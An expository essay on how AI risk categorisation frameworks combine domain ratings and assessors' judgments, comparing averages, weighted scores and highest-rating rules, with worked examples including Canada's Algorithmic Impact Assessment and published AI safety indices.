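# Qualitative Consensus and Composite Scoring in AI Risk Categorisation: When One Serious Concern Should Decide

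## Two choices behind a risk category: combining domains and combining assessors

AI risk categorisation sorts AI systems into a few classes, or categories, according to the harm they could do. Each category carries duties or restrictions. One system can do unrelated kinds of harm. For example, it might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, treat job applicants unfairly and leak personal data. Assessors therefore tend to look at each kind of harm, called a domain, separately and give the system a level, its rating, in each. An aggregation rule is the procedure for turning these ratings into one category.

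The risk category assigned to an AI system can determine which obligations and controls apply to it. *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Coringrato, 2025) describes risk-based regulation as oversight in proportion to the perceived severity or likelihood of harm, which often lets regulators impose different obligations on different activities. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which has four tiers and binding obligations for high-risk systems, and proposes three tiers for AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence. The lowest tier calls for controls such as documentation and audit logs, the middle tier adds a kill switch and closer monitoring, and the top tier adds third-party validation. Risk tiers also help communication, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance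 Initiative (AIGI, 2025), because they make clear which harms a system might present and what its developer is doing to prevent them.

So a system in the wrong category gets the wrong safeguards. If a seriously risky system is put in a mild category, people treat it as acceptable and release it with ordinary checks, which is called a miss. The opposite error, a false alarm, places burdens meant for a dangerous system on an acceptable one.

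### One model, six ratings

Take an invented general-purpose model, one that people can put to many different uses. Five assessors have rated it from 1 (minimal) to 5 (severe) in six domains, and they agree on these ratings:

| Domain | Agreed rating |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 5 |
| Biological misuse | 1 |
| Loss of control | 2 |
| Manipulation | 1 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Cyber misuse is the risk that the model helps people attack computer systems, and biological misuse is the risk that it helps someone make a pathogen or toxin. Loss of control is the risk that the model acts against the wishes of the people who run it.

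The scale is ordinal, so a 5 is worse than a 4, but the distance between them isn't defined. Coarse levels are defensible for events with little data. For new or rare events with little history, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend estimates in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities that nobody could derive from data.

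### Combining the domains

The average of the six ratings is (5 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 6 = 2.0, and the highest rating is 5. With the same evidence and no disagreement among the assessors, averaging the ratings puts the model near the bottom of the scale, while taking the highest puts it at the top.

A composite score is one number calculated from the domain ratings, usually as a weighted sum or an average. An average is compensatory, meaning that low ratings in some domains can offset a high rating in another. In the example, the cyber rating is three points above the average of 2.0 and the three ratings of 1 are each one point below it, so they cancel out. A model rated 2 in every domain would have the same average.

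The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who build indices of country performance, gives the standard account of weighted sums. A surplus in one dimension can offset a deficit in another, so the weights are really trade-offs, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. This is true even when the weights are equal. The handbook advises that a non-compensatory logic may be necessary where several goals are equally legitimate and important, which is usually the case when the dimensions are very different in kind. Cyber attacks and discrimination seem to fit that description, though the handbook's own examples are economic, social and environmental.

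A rule is non-compensatory if at least some high ratings cannot be offset by lower ones. The simplest is the highest-rating rule, which sets the category equal to the worst domain rating. This rule is a form of override, a provision that lets a single finding set or raise the category regardless of the other ratings. A veto threshold is more limited, since exceeding it in one domain rules out a favourable overall result but leaves the remaining categories open. Escalation sends the case to fuller review without yet fixing its category.

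The highest-rating rule also discards information. It gives the example model the same rating as a model rated 5 in all six domains, while the average separates the two at 2.0 and 5.0. Both rules assume that a 5 for cyber misuse is comparable to a 5 for privacy. The average also assumes that the steps between levels are equal in size, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

The same choice can arise within a single domain, when many test results are combined into one score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for evidence under the AI Act's code of practice, includes both options. Mean aggregation includes every scored condition. Worst-case aggregation keeps only the lowest safety score for each test item, then averages those minima across a cluster of items. A cluster in which ninety-nine items have a minimum of 100 and one has a minimum of 0 would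 therefore still score 99. Anyone who applies a highest-rating rule across domains should check how each domain's rating was calculated.

### Combining the assessors

An organisation can use both expert consensus and numerical scoring, because they mostly answer different questions. Consensus combines the judgments of several assessors, whereas a composite score combines ratings from different risk domains. The score still depends on people, because someone has to supply the ratings. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, observe that current industry methods rely heavily on subjective judgment. One group also does not always know enough. AIGI suggests that AI companies, which test what their models can do, may need outside bodies to tell them about the wider risk environment.

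Suppose the five assessors rate cyber misuse at 5, 5, 5, 3 and 2 before they meet, and all five give the agreed ratings in every other domain. Their cyber ratings average 4.0. They then discuss the ratings and settle on 5 by consensus. Some bodies take consensus to mean unanimity, while others take it to mean only that nobody objects, which is the sense used here. With two ways of combining assessors' ratings and two ways of combining domains, there are four results.

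| | Average of the domains | Highest domain rating |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the assessors | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Consensus of the assessors | 2.0 | 5 |

The lower left cell is a panel that uses a formula: its members deliberate over each rating and then hand the six ratings to an average. The lower right cell is a panel that applies a highest-rating rule. In the top row nobody needs to meet at all. (A panel might also skip the separate ratings and agree on a category directly, in which case both combinations happen inside one conversation and an outsider will have trouble telling which rule the members followed.)

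With these numbers, how the domains are combined matters much more than how the assessors' ratings are combined, but this is not always so. If one assessor rates cyber misuse at 5 and the other four rate it at 1, the average is 1.8. That is below the 2 for loss of control, so taking the highest domain rating gives 2. If the lone assessor had persuaded the panel, the same rule would have given 5. A rule that is non-compensatory across domains cannot restore a concern that averaging across assessors has already hidden.

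Projects make these two choices differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, for example, published results from a Delphi study, in which experts typically give their views over several rounds. The results combine assessors but not domains, because they give the average expert rating for each risk separately.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, combine both, with a different formula for each. Their assessors are three AI models, which scored the answers of eleven models to 901 socially sensitive prompts on bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (roughly, whether the answer is trustworthy as information). To combine the three judges' scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ they calculate

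τ · ln[(e^(x₁/τ) + e^(x₂/τ) + e^(x₃/τ)) / 3], with τ = 0.20,

which lies between the average and the maximum. If the judges gave 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the average would be 0.37, the maximum 0.9 and this formula about 0.69. To combine the four domains they use

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄),

where each h is the combined score in one domain. Scores of 0.69, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an H of about 0.77. H can never fall below the worst domain. So in this design an unworried judge partly offsets a worried one, but a clean domain does nothing to offset a bad one. Abhishek and colleagues offer H for comparing models and warn against reading it as a probability of real-world harm.

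The order of the two combinations can matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* illustrates the problem with a three-judge court. A defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The court therefore accepts each point by two to one, which makes the defendant liable, but it also votes two to one against liability.

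A highest-rating rule has the same structure with "or" in place of "and". Say that a system belongs in the serious category if any domain reaches 4. Of five assessors, one puts only cyber misuse that high, one only biological misuse and one only loss of control; the remaining two find nothing serious. If the group votes domain by domain, each concern loses by four to one and the system is not serious. If each assessor first reaches a category and the group then votes on categories, the system is serious by three to two. (Plain averages escape this: averaging people first or domains first gives the same number, provided everyone rates every domain.)

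Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. The theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007 that, when issues are linked as they are in the court case, only a dictatorship meets four mild-looking conditions: the rule accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, returns a complete and consistent result, settles each proposition separately and respects unanimity. One way out is to stop settling each proposition separately, and instead vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. For a risk category, this means settling the domain ratings first and then applying the rule that combines them. This preserves the ratings for others to inspect, but as the five-assessor vote shows, it can also override a majority's concern when its members are concerned about different domains.

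### Twelve frameworks in 2024

In May 2024, Schmitz, Mock and colleagues surveyed published frameworks in *A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks*, which gives some idea of how such frameworks combine domains. They started with the jurisdictions in an OECD AI policy database that had at least five binding or similar measures on new technologies, then added frameworks discussed in earlier reviews and a keyword search of the main EU institutions' websites. They kept only documents that gave at least some direction on combining risks and came from governments, national standards work, industry associations or AI institutes, excluding purely academic proposals and company publications. The twelve remaining frameworks are a selection, so they can't be used to estimate how common any rule is worldwide.

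Most of the twelve encourage assessors to put numbers on individual risks. Far fewer give a definite rule for what to do with the numbers next. Schmitz and colleagues found three kinds:

- **Maximum.** The worst dimension sets the result, as in the German Data Ethics Commission's criticality pyramid and the Alan Turing Institute's framework on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- **Average.** A framework known as VCIO, which breaks values down into criteria, indicators and observable facts, averages the scores.
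- **Sums with subtraction.** One questionnaire-based framework adds some sets of points and subtracts others.

In the running example, the maximum is 5 and the average is 2.0. The sum is 12 before any subtraction, but it can't be interpreted until someone sets the cut-offs. The criticality pyramid takes its maximum without quantifying the risks, which is possible because a maximum depends only on the order of the levels.

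None of the three rules has weights that change with the context of use. The questionnaire scores context as one more item in the sum, so a given impact gets the same points in a hospital as in a shop. Frameworks with only general guidance allow for context by leaving the weighing to the assessors. Schmitz and colleagues see a trade-off between a fixed rule, which produces comparable results with less effort, and free judgement, which fits the case better but depends on who makes it. They propose a set of profiles for particular uses, each with its own weights. The four features on which they compared the frameworks do not include how several assessors should reach one rating, so the survey is evidence only about combining domains.

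*AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the actions of AI agents, uses one set of weights for dimensions and another for the contexts within each dimension. It also measures concentration to flag cases where the average risk is low but one or two combinations of context and dimension account for most of the remaining risk. Liu and colleagues (2026) still use a fixed rule in which any single high score puts an agent in the top tier.

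Context weights would not settle the running example, however, because they require assessors to know where the system will be used, and the assessors of a general-purpose model do not. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that such models need assessment standards that work without a defined application. Until someone deploys the model, its five assessors have little information beyond its capabilities and safeguards, and they still need a rule for whether the other ratings can offset the cyber rating of 5.

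## How weighted scores are built and how they lose a serious concern

A weighted score lets the other ratings offset the cyber rating of 5. The weights, chosen before anyone looked at the model, determine how much they can offset it.

The designers of such a score first write questions and attach points to the possible answers. They then normalise the points, which means converting each domain's total to a common scale, so that a domain with forty questions doesn't outweigh a domain with four just because it is longer. Next they give each domain a weight, multiply each rating r by its weight w, and add up the results:

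S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆, where the weights sum to 1.

Finally, they set cut-offs that turn the score into a category. In the running example, a score of 2.5 or more means medium and 3.5 or more means high. With equal weights, the model scores 2.0, so it goes into the low category despite its 5 for cyber misuse.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Real schemes often merge some of these steps. Canadian federal departments have to complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, before they use an automated system to make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as whether somebody gets a benefit or a work permit. It has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, meaning the measures that reduce the risk. In the version current in May 2026, the risk points are spread over six areas:

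| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of risk points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13.0% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10.1% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8.9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4.7% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30.8% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 32.5% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The areas are not normalised or weighted separately, so each area's maximum points act as its weight. The questions about data, such as its source and how secret it is, can add slightly more to the score than all the questions about impact, which cover people's rights, health and economic interests and how long the effects last. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the Secretariat sets each question's points by judging its significance relative to the other questions.

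A department adds up its risk points to get a raw impact score out of 169, and its mitigation points to get a mitigation score out of 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum (at least 62 points), the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score is unchanged. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV at 76% or more.

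A hypothetical project with 95 raw points scores 56%, which puts it at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, and moves it to Level II. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but allows the system to decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. Level III also requires approval from the department's deputy head, which Level II does not.

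The deduction is itself compensatory. It reduces the whole raw score regardless of which risks the mitigation addresses, and the 77 mitigation points combine consultation with measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A team that consulted nobody would lose 10 points but could still score 67 and receive the full deduction.

The raw score can also hide a serious concern. A project with all 52 points for impact and none in any other area would score 31% and land in Level II, which the Secretariat defines as moderate impact. A real project would score some points elsewhere, since every system uses some data, but it would need about 34 of them to reach Level III. Within the impact area, the average question carries at most 2.6 points, or 1.5% of the total. Assessors answer separate questions on rights, health, economic interests and so on, each with four steps from little to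 very high impact (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). One answer of "very high" for health therefore moves the score very little, unless that question carries far more points than the average. A decision could fit the directive's description of Level IV, which covers decisions likely to have very high and often irreversible impacts, and still score Level II.

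Officials who don't know the answer to a question have to select the option with the lowest score, which tends to lower the result. However, the 2025 wording has an "unsure" option for a few questions, such as whether the training data contain biases. Making officials select the highest-scoring option when they don't know the answer would push many projects into high levels at the design stage, when officials know least about them.

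Officials have little room to depart from the result. Under the 2023 directive, departments apply the requirements "as determined by" the assessment, and no clause lets an official set a different level because the score looks wrong. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, did not change that wording. The government amended the directive in June 2025 (*Progress on AI in government*), and the current guidance for the tool still allows a change of level only through a new assessment with updated information. A department can presumably take more precautions than its level requires, but it can't raise the level because of one worrying answer.

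Judgement enters through the answers instead. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), expert reviewers check the answers against the available information to confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that would warrant an update, they stop until the department has dealt with them. But this review is compulsory only from Level II upwards, so a project wrongly scored at Level I misses the check that would probably have caught the error. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in recalculating benefit claims give an example of a Level I result. The system had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 on an older version of the questionnaire, with no deduction. At that level, the department did not have to arrange a peer review or a public notice.

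### Weights as exchange rates

As the OECD points out, weights are really trade-offs. If cyber misuse has a weight of 0.4 and privacy a weight of 0.1, a one-point rise in the cyber misuse rating is offset by a four-point fall in the privacy rating. This ratio is the same all along the scale, so a rise from 4 to 5 in cyber misuse counts no more than a rise from 1 to 2. With equal weights, the trade-off is one for one, so a model whose cyber misuse rating rises from 4 to 5 keeps the same score if its privacy rating falls from 2 to 1. Six domains involve fifteen such trade-offs, one for each pair. Designers accept all fifteen when they adopt a set of weights, even if they would never agree to some of them if asked directly.

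Could better weights rescue the cyber rating in the running example? Let w be the weight of cyber misuse and let the other five domains share the rest equally. Their ratings average 1.4, so the score is

S = 5w + 1.4(1 − w) = 1.4 + 3.6w.

The weighted score reaches 2.5 and the medium category only if cyber misuse has about 31% of the total weight, nearly twice its equal share. Cyber misuse needs about 58% of the weight for the score to reach 3.5 and the high category.

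An assessment with 58% of its weight on cyber misuse mostly measures cyber risk. If two of the ratings are swapped, so that the model gets 5 for biological misuse and 1 for cyber misuse, the weights chosen to protect against hackers give it a score of 1.5, lower than the 2.0 it would get with equal weights.

Other sets of weights run into the same limit. A model with a 5 in one domain and a 1 in all the others scores 1 + 4w, where w is the weight of the bad domain, so that domain needs 62.5% of the weight to make the model high-risk. Two domains can't both have that much, so no set of weights protects every domain. (The figure for the running example is lower because two of its other ratings are 2s. The designers could even bring the example to exactly 3.5 by giving half the weight to cyber misuse and half to loss of control, but the remaining four domains would then count for nothing.)

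Lowering the cut-off doesn't help much either. With equal weights, one 5 and five 1s average 1.67. If the high category started at 1.67, it would also include a model rated 2 in four domains and 1 in the other two, even though nobody considers that model dangerous in any respect.

### Longer lists and lower scores

An average also depends on domains unrelated to the concern. Suppose the assessors add environmental damage and copyright to their list and rate the model 1 in both. Its score drops from 2.0 to 14/8 = 1.75, even though the model is as useful to a hacker as before. Adding six such domains instead of two would lower the score to 1.5.

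Splitting a highly rated domain has the opposite effect. If the assessors split cyber misuse into three domains, such as finding software flaws, writing malicious code and running attacks, and rate the model 5 in each, the average rises to 22/8 = 2.75 and the model becomes medium-risk. Whoever chooses the domains therefore also sets their weights, perhaps without noticing. A developer who wants a low score can propose adding low-rated domains, and the longer list will look more thorough.

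This can happen in Canada's assessment because a project's level depends on its percentage of the maximum score. A project with 87 of 169 points scores 51.5%, which puts it in Level III. If the Secretariat added questions worth 10 points and the project scored nothing on them, its score would fall to 48.6%, which is in Level II. Kaye reports that the Secretariat has adjusted the scoring as it added questions, which gives it a chance to correct for this.

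The dilution gets worse when averages feed into other averages, as in VCIO, the averaging framework in Schmitz and colleagues' survey. If a value such as privacy had three criteria with three indicators each, all equally weighted, each indicator would make up a ninth of the result. One rating of 5 and eight ratings of 1 would average about 1.4. The group that devised VCIO proposed showing each value separately, much like the energy label on a refrigerator, so at least a good transparency result can't hide a bad one for privacy.

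### Adding and multiplying ranks

A second model, rated 3 for cyber misuse and 2 in every other domain, averages 2.17, while the model in the running example averages 2.0, so the second model appears riskier. But the ratings from 1 to 5 give only the order of the levels, not the distances between them. If the assessors labelled the top level 7 instead of 5, their judgements would be the same, but the first model would average 2.33 and appear riskier than the second. If each step meant ten times the harm, the first model's lead would be far wider. The highest-rating rule ranks the first model above the second under either labelling.

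Louis Anthony Cox studied a related problem in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid on which assessors rate a harm's likelihood and severity to find its priority. Cox showed that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher priority, and that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth. When severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones. This is a problem for AI risk categorisation because many of the most feared harms are thought to be unlikely.

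Douglas Hubbard and Dylan Evans went further in *Problems with Scoring Methods and Ordinal Scales in Risk Assessment* (2010). They reviewed research on how people judge risks and understand verbal labels, and concluded that the benefit users see in such scores is probably illusory in most cases. Different people attach different probabilities to a word like "likely", but their answers are scored as if they meant the same thing. Hubbard and Evans want assessors to state probabilities instead. These may be hard to obtain for a new general-purpose model, which is why Wisakanto and colleagues settled for wide bands. Part of the criticism also applies to the highest-rating rule, since taking the maximum of inconsistently used labels is no more meaningful than averaging them.

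In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding the ways a product could fail, engineers rate each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often its cause arises) and detection (where 10 means hardest to detect). Traditionally, they multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. A failure rated 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection gets 90, and so does one rated 3, 6 and 5. The first might be a rare loss of braking and the second a fairly common rattle, but an engineer who sorts by the number will treat them as equals. Such ties are common because the thousand possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different numbers.

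In 2019 the American and German car-industry associations published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a table. The associations objected that the number gives severity, occurrence and detection equal importance, so very different combinations can look alike and the team can't tell which to deal with first. The table assigns each combination a high, medium or low priority for action, with most emphasis on severity, then occurrence, then detection. It gives the severe failure above medium priority and the mild one low priority. Even so, a failure rated 9 for severity has low priority if its occurrence rating is 1.

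*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) keeps the multiplication but is designed to make severe cases count for more. It sorts failures from over 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, it combines likelihood and impact through an exponential function that reflects aversion to risk, then adjusts the result for the sensitivity of the context, governance, technical exposure, deployment and the risk that remains after safeguards. Finally, it simulates many possible outcomes to estimate how unstable the score is and how bad the worst cases could be.

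A steep curve stops the top of the scale from being squeezed together. But if it is applied to the finished product, it can't separate two cases whose products are equal. For example, 9 × 2 and 3 × 6 both equal 18, so they get the same score under any transformation. The simulations are useful for showing that a score is uncertain, but they don't establish whether other scores should be allowed to offset a 5 for cyber misuse.

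### Answers that stop just short of a cut-off

Cut-offs also give people a reason to skew their answers. In the 2008 edition of its manual on failure analysis, the American car-industry association advised against requiring action above a fixed risk priority number, because team members might then spend their time justifying a lower rating for occurrence or detection instead of fixing the product.

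Canadian departments can do something similar. They answer the questions about their own systems, and an older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displayed the scores on the page and invited people to use it as many times as they needed. This is sensible for a team that wants to improve its design, but it also lets a team whose system scores 52% find out which answer would bring it down to Level II. People can honestly disagree about whether an impact is "moderate" or "high", so the team could choose the answer that lowers its score without lying.

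This shows only an opportunity and a motive. Departments have to publish their final results, and from Level II upwards reviewers compare the answers with the documents, both of which should discourage the practice. If it were common, an unusual number of projects would score just below 50%. Kaye reports that 22 assessments had been published by August 2024. That is too few for a convincing test.

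A weighted score makes shading needlessly easy, because changing the rating in any domain can change the category. If a model's six ratings add up to 15, its average is exactly 2.5 and it is medium-risk. Lowering the privacy rating by one step makes it low-risk, even if cyber misuse was the reason for the medium category and that rating hasn't changed.

### What averages hide in published safety scores

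The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard from September 2026, gives some idea of how much an average can hide. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* describes tests of 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, grouped into four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The researchers gave each item to a model in several altered forms, such as in different words or inside a simulated workplace, and scored its responses, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. When they counted only the worst response to each item instead of averaging them all, the models' scores fell by between 14.8 and 36.6 points out of 100.

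The falls were uneven enough to separate models that had looked identical:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 | 23.0 |

The last three models have nearly the same average score, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's worst-case score is more than 13 points below those of the other two.

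The lowest of several scores can't be above their average, so any inconsistency in a model's responses produces a fall, even if it is only noise. The rewriting may also have changed what some items test. A human who compared 96 altered items with the originals judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. The exact size of the fall therefore doesn't measure hidden danger, though differences between models with the same average are harder to explain by these effects.

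"Worst case" also has a narrow meaning here, because the result is an average of the minima for the separate test items. The researchers average the four domains as well, and in the overview published with the paper, each of the nine companies has an overall score that matches the plain mean of its domain scores. For example, xAI scores 65.4 for weapons, 71.2 for cyber offence, 60.2 for loss of control and 41.4 for manipulation, and 59.6 overall. A highest-rating rule, which here means taking the least safe domain, would give xAI 41.4. Someone who switches the dashboard to its worst-case view might easily think they had already applied this rule.

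The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The index grades companies on their safety practices, so its domains include governance and information sharing as well as harms. In the summer 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, but got a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI more capable than humans. OpenAI got a C overall and an F for existential safety. No company did better than a D in that domain. The Institute has since published newer editions, including one for summer 2026, so these grades don't show where the companies stand now.

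A company can fail one domain and still get a C overall. On the usual American scale, an F is worth 0 points, a C 2 and a B 3. With six domains, a company that fails one needs to average only 2.4 in the other five, somewhat better than a C. The overall grade may seem reasonable to a reader who wants to know how well a company is run, but someone who wants to know whether it could control a very powerful system needs the grade for that domain instead, which the Institute also publishes.

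### The case for scores

People who design these scores know that they simplify. Their argument is largely about what happens without them. Muhammad and colleagues complain that most governance frameworks describe what good risk management looks like but give no way to compare one system with another, so that an engineer can't tell whether false statements from a chatbot are a bigger problem than declining accuracy in a recommendation system. Auditors, too, find it hard to work with an assessment that has no quantitative result. (Muhammad and colleagues say that algorithmic impact assessments stop short of structured scores, but Canada's plainly has one.)

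A fixed formula is more repeatable than a discussion because the same answers always produce the same level, whoever applies it. This is valuable when the level determines someone's duties, because a department can reasonably complain if its neighbour got a lighter category for the same system. But two teams can still answer the questions differently for the same system and get different levels. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of Canada's assessment, acknowledged to Kaye that the quality of the completed assessments varies. He also suggested that the computer specialists who often did the early ones may have lacked the background in law and human rights that some questions need.

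Scores can also be inspected. Anyone can work out that the impact questions in Canada's assessment carry 31% of the points, argue that this is too little and propose another figure. If a panel gave impact the same modest influence in its deliberations, there would be no figure to check. The published assessments are also the immigration lawyer William Tao's main public source on the automated systems that help to decide his clients' cases. But people don't always see the limits of a score they can inspect. When the makers of the Systemic Risk Index surveyed 21 users, 20 were confident that they understood what the displayed score meant, but only 10 thought they understood what it did not represent.

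Scoring also takes less time and expertise than review. A department can fill in a questionnaire with its own staff, but the peer review that follows may take one to three months and needs at least one qualified expert. A government with hundreds of minor systems could not convene a committee for each, and a rough sorting by score lets experts spend their time on the systems that appear to need it. How well formulas classify compared with experts has to be tested, and formulas have often done better than their critics expect.

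A scoring rule can have all these advantages without letting low ratings in some domains offset a high rating in another. Using the highest of the six ratings is just as repeatable, easier to inspect and takes no more work. A weighted sum, however, can reflect several moderate problems that no single rating would reveal. Whether that is worth the risk of obscuring a rating of 5 depends on how the harms combine.

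## When risks should be averaged, added or judged by the worst

Harms from separate domains usually add up. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a cyber attack that would cost £100 million and a 10% chance of leaking personal data at a cost of £1 million. The expected harm (cost times probability) is £1 million for the attack and £100,000 for the leak, or £1.1 million in total. Fixing the leak would reduce the total to £1 million but leave the expected harm from the attack unchanged. Adding works even if the two events tend to happen together, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

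The main argument for overrides is that an average lets a low risk in one domain offset a high risk in another, even though a model that never leaks personal data is no less useful to a hacker. If assessors knew the expected harm in every domain, they could add up the figures and would need neither an average nor an override. They have only ratings, so the best rule depends on how much harm each rating represents.

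### From ratings to harm

On the scale from 1 to 5, each level could mean ten times as much expected harm as the level below, or twice as much.

| Rating | Harm on a tenfold scale | Harm on a doubling scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 | 4 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 16 |

On the tenfold scale, the running example has a total harm of 10,000 + 1 + 10 + 1 + 10 + 1 = 10,023. Cyber misuse accounts for 99.8% of this, so someone who looks only at the worst rating misses almost none of the harm. The average rating of 2.0 corresponds to a harm of 10, about a thousandth of the total.

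Dividing by six explains only a little of this gap, since the average harm per domain is still about 1,670. Most of it comes from averaging the ratings instead of the harms. When each level multiplies the harm, the average rating corresponds to the geometric mean of the harms, which here is the sixth root of their product. Averaging the ratings therefore lets a one-level fall in one domain offset a one-level rise in another, even though raising the cyber rating from 4 to 5 adds 9,000 units of harm and lowering the privacy rating from 2 to 1 removes only 9.

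On the doubling scale, the example totals 23, including 16 from cyber misuse. A model rated 3 in all six domains totals 24. The highest-rating rule puts the example two levels above the second model, even though the example does slightly less harm in total.

| Measure | Running example | Six ratings of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest rating | 5 | 3 |
| Total harm, doubling scale | 23 | 24 |
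| Total harm, tenfold scale | 10,023 | 600 |

The two models do equal harm if each level multiplies the harm by about 2.1. Above that factor, the example is worse.

More generally, suppose there are n domains and each level multiplies the harm by b. If the harm in the worst domain is H, the total lies between H and nH, because no other domain can exceed H. With six domains on a tenfold scale, the total is at most 6H, which is less than one level above the worst rating. On a doubling scale, it can be more than two and a half levels above. If b is at least n, a model with a higher worst rating always has a higher total, so with six domains, b must be at least six for the highest-rating rule to be safe in every case.

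There are reasons to think the factor is often large. The order-of-magnitude bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend would make a tenfold scale. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that complex systems, including AI systems and the people who build and use them, tend to produce many tiny events and a few very large ones. When losses follow that pattern, the largest few make up much of the total. However, she adds that nobody can predict exactly what the large events will be, so a rating of 1 may only mean that the assessors have not thought of the relevant accident.

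The factor is partly a policy choice. Kaminski describes how American regulators used a factor of one hundred to convert results from animal studies of carcinogens in food into effects on humans. They had chosen the number largely by intuition, though it looked scientific. An organisation that assumes a tenfold scale because it wants cyber misuse to decide the category is making a similar choice, and it should at least state that reason.

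Both calculations also assume that a given rating means the same harm in every domain. If every level of biological misuse meant 1,000 times more harm than the same level of cyber misuse, a biological rating of 3 would mean more harm than a cyber rating of 5. The highest-rating rule would then pick the wrong domain. Designers can reduce this problem by defining the levels in comparable terms, such as deaths or losses, though such definitions are hard to write for discrimination or manipulation.

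### When moderate risks accumulate

The highest-rating rule ignores everything below the worst rating, so it can miss a large number of moderate risks. On the tenfold scale, ten ratings of 3 add up to a harm of 1,000, the same as one rating of 4, but the highest-rating rule still gives 3. On the doubling scale, just two ratings of 3 match a 4.

In the running example, this hardly matters on the tenfold scale. Even six ratings of 4 would total 6,000, well below a single 5. But a framework with thirty domains could easily have ten moderate risks, and three ratings of 4 with twenty ratings of 3 would total 5,000, plus a little for the remaining seven. With a total score, the designers can set the cut-off to separate this case from a single 4 or to group them together, whereas a highest-rating rule always puts both in the same category.

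The highest rating and the average also depend on how the designers divide up the domains. Suppose a domain rated 4 on the tenfold scale contains ten separate problems, each responsible for a tenth of its harm. If the designers make each problem a separate domain, they get ten ratings of 3, and the highest rating falls from 4 to 3 although the model hasn't changed. Splitting a highly rated domain can instead raise an average. The total harm stays at 1,000 however the designers divide the domain. Adding low-rated domains also barely changes the total. In the running example, two more domains rated 1 raise it from 10,023 to 10,025.

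Harm can also accumulate across systems. Ten models run by one company, each with a total harm of 100, together do as much harm as one model with a total of 1,000. Assessors who rate each model separately cannot detect this combined harm, whether they average the ratings, add them or use the highest.

### What an average can measure

Averaging is useful when the numbers all estimate the same thing. If five assessors independently estimate the harm from cyber misuse, and some guess too high while others guess too low, averaging partly cancels their errors. A privacy rating measures something else, so averaging it with a cyber misuse rating doesn't cancel any errors.

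Averaging also works when only one of several risks can occur. Suppose a customer will use a model in one of six equally likely settings, each with one of the harms in the running example. The expected harm is then the average, 10,023 / 6, or about 1,670. This is more than a rating of 4 represents on the tenfold scale, so averaging the ratings, which gives 2.0, understates the expected harm even in this case. The domains in a risk assessment usually aren't alternatives, because one release can expose people to all six harms.

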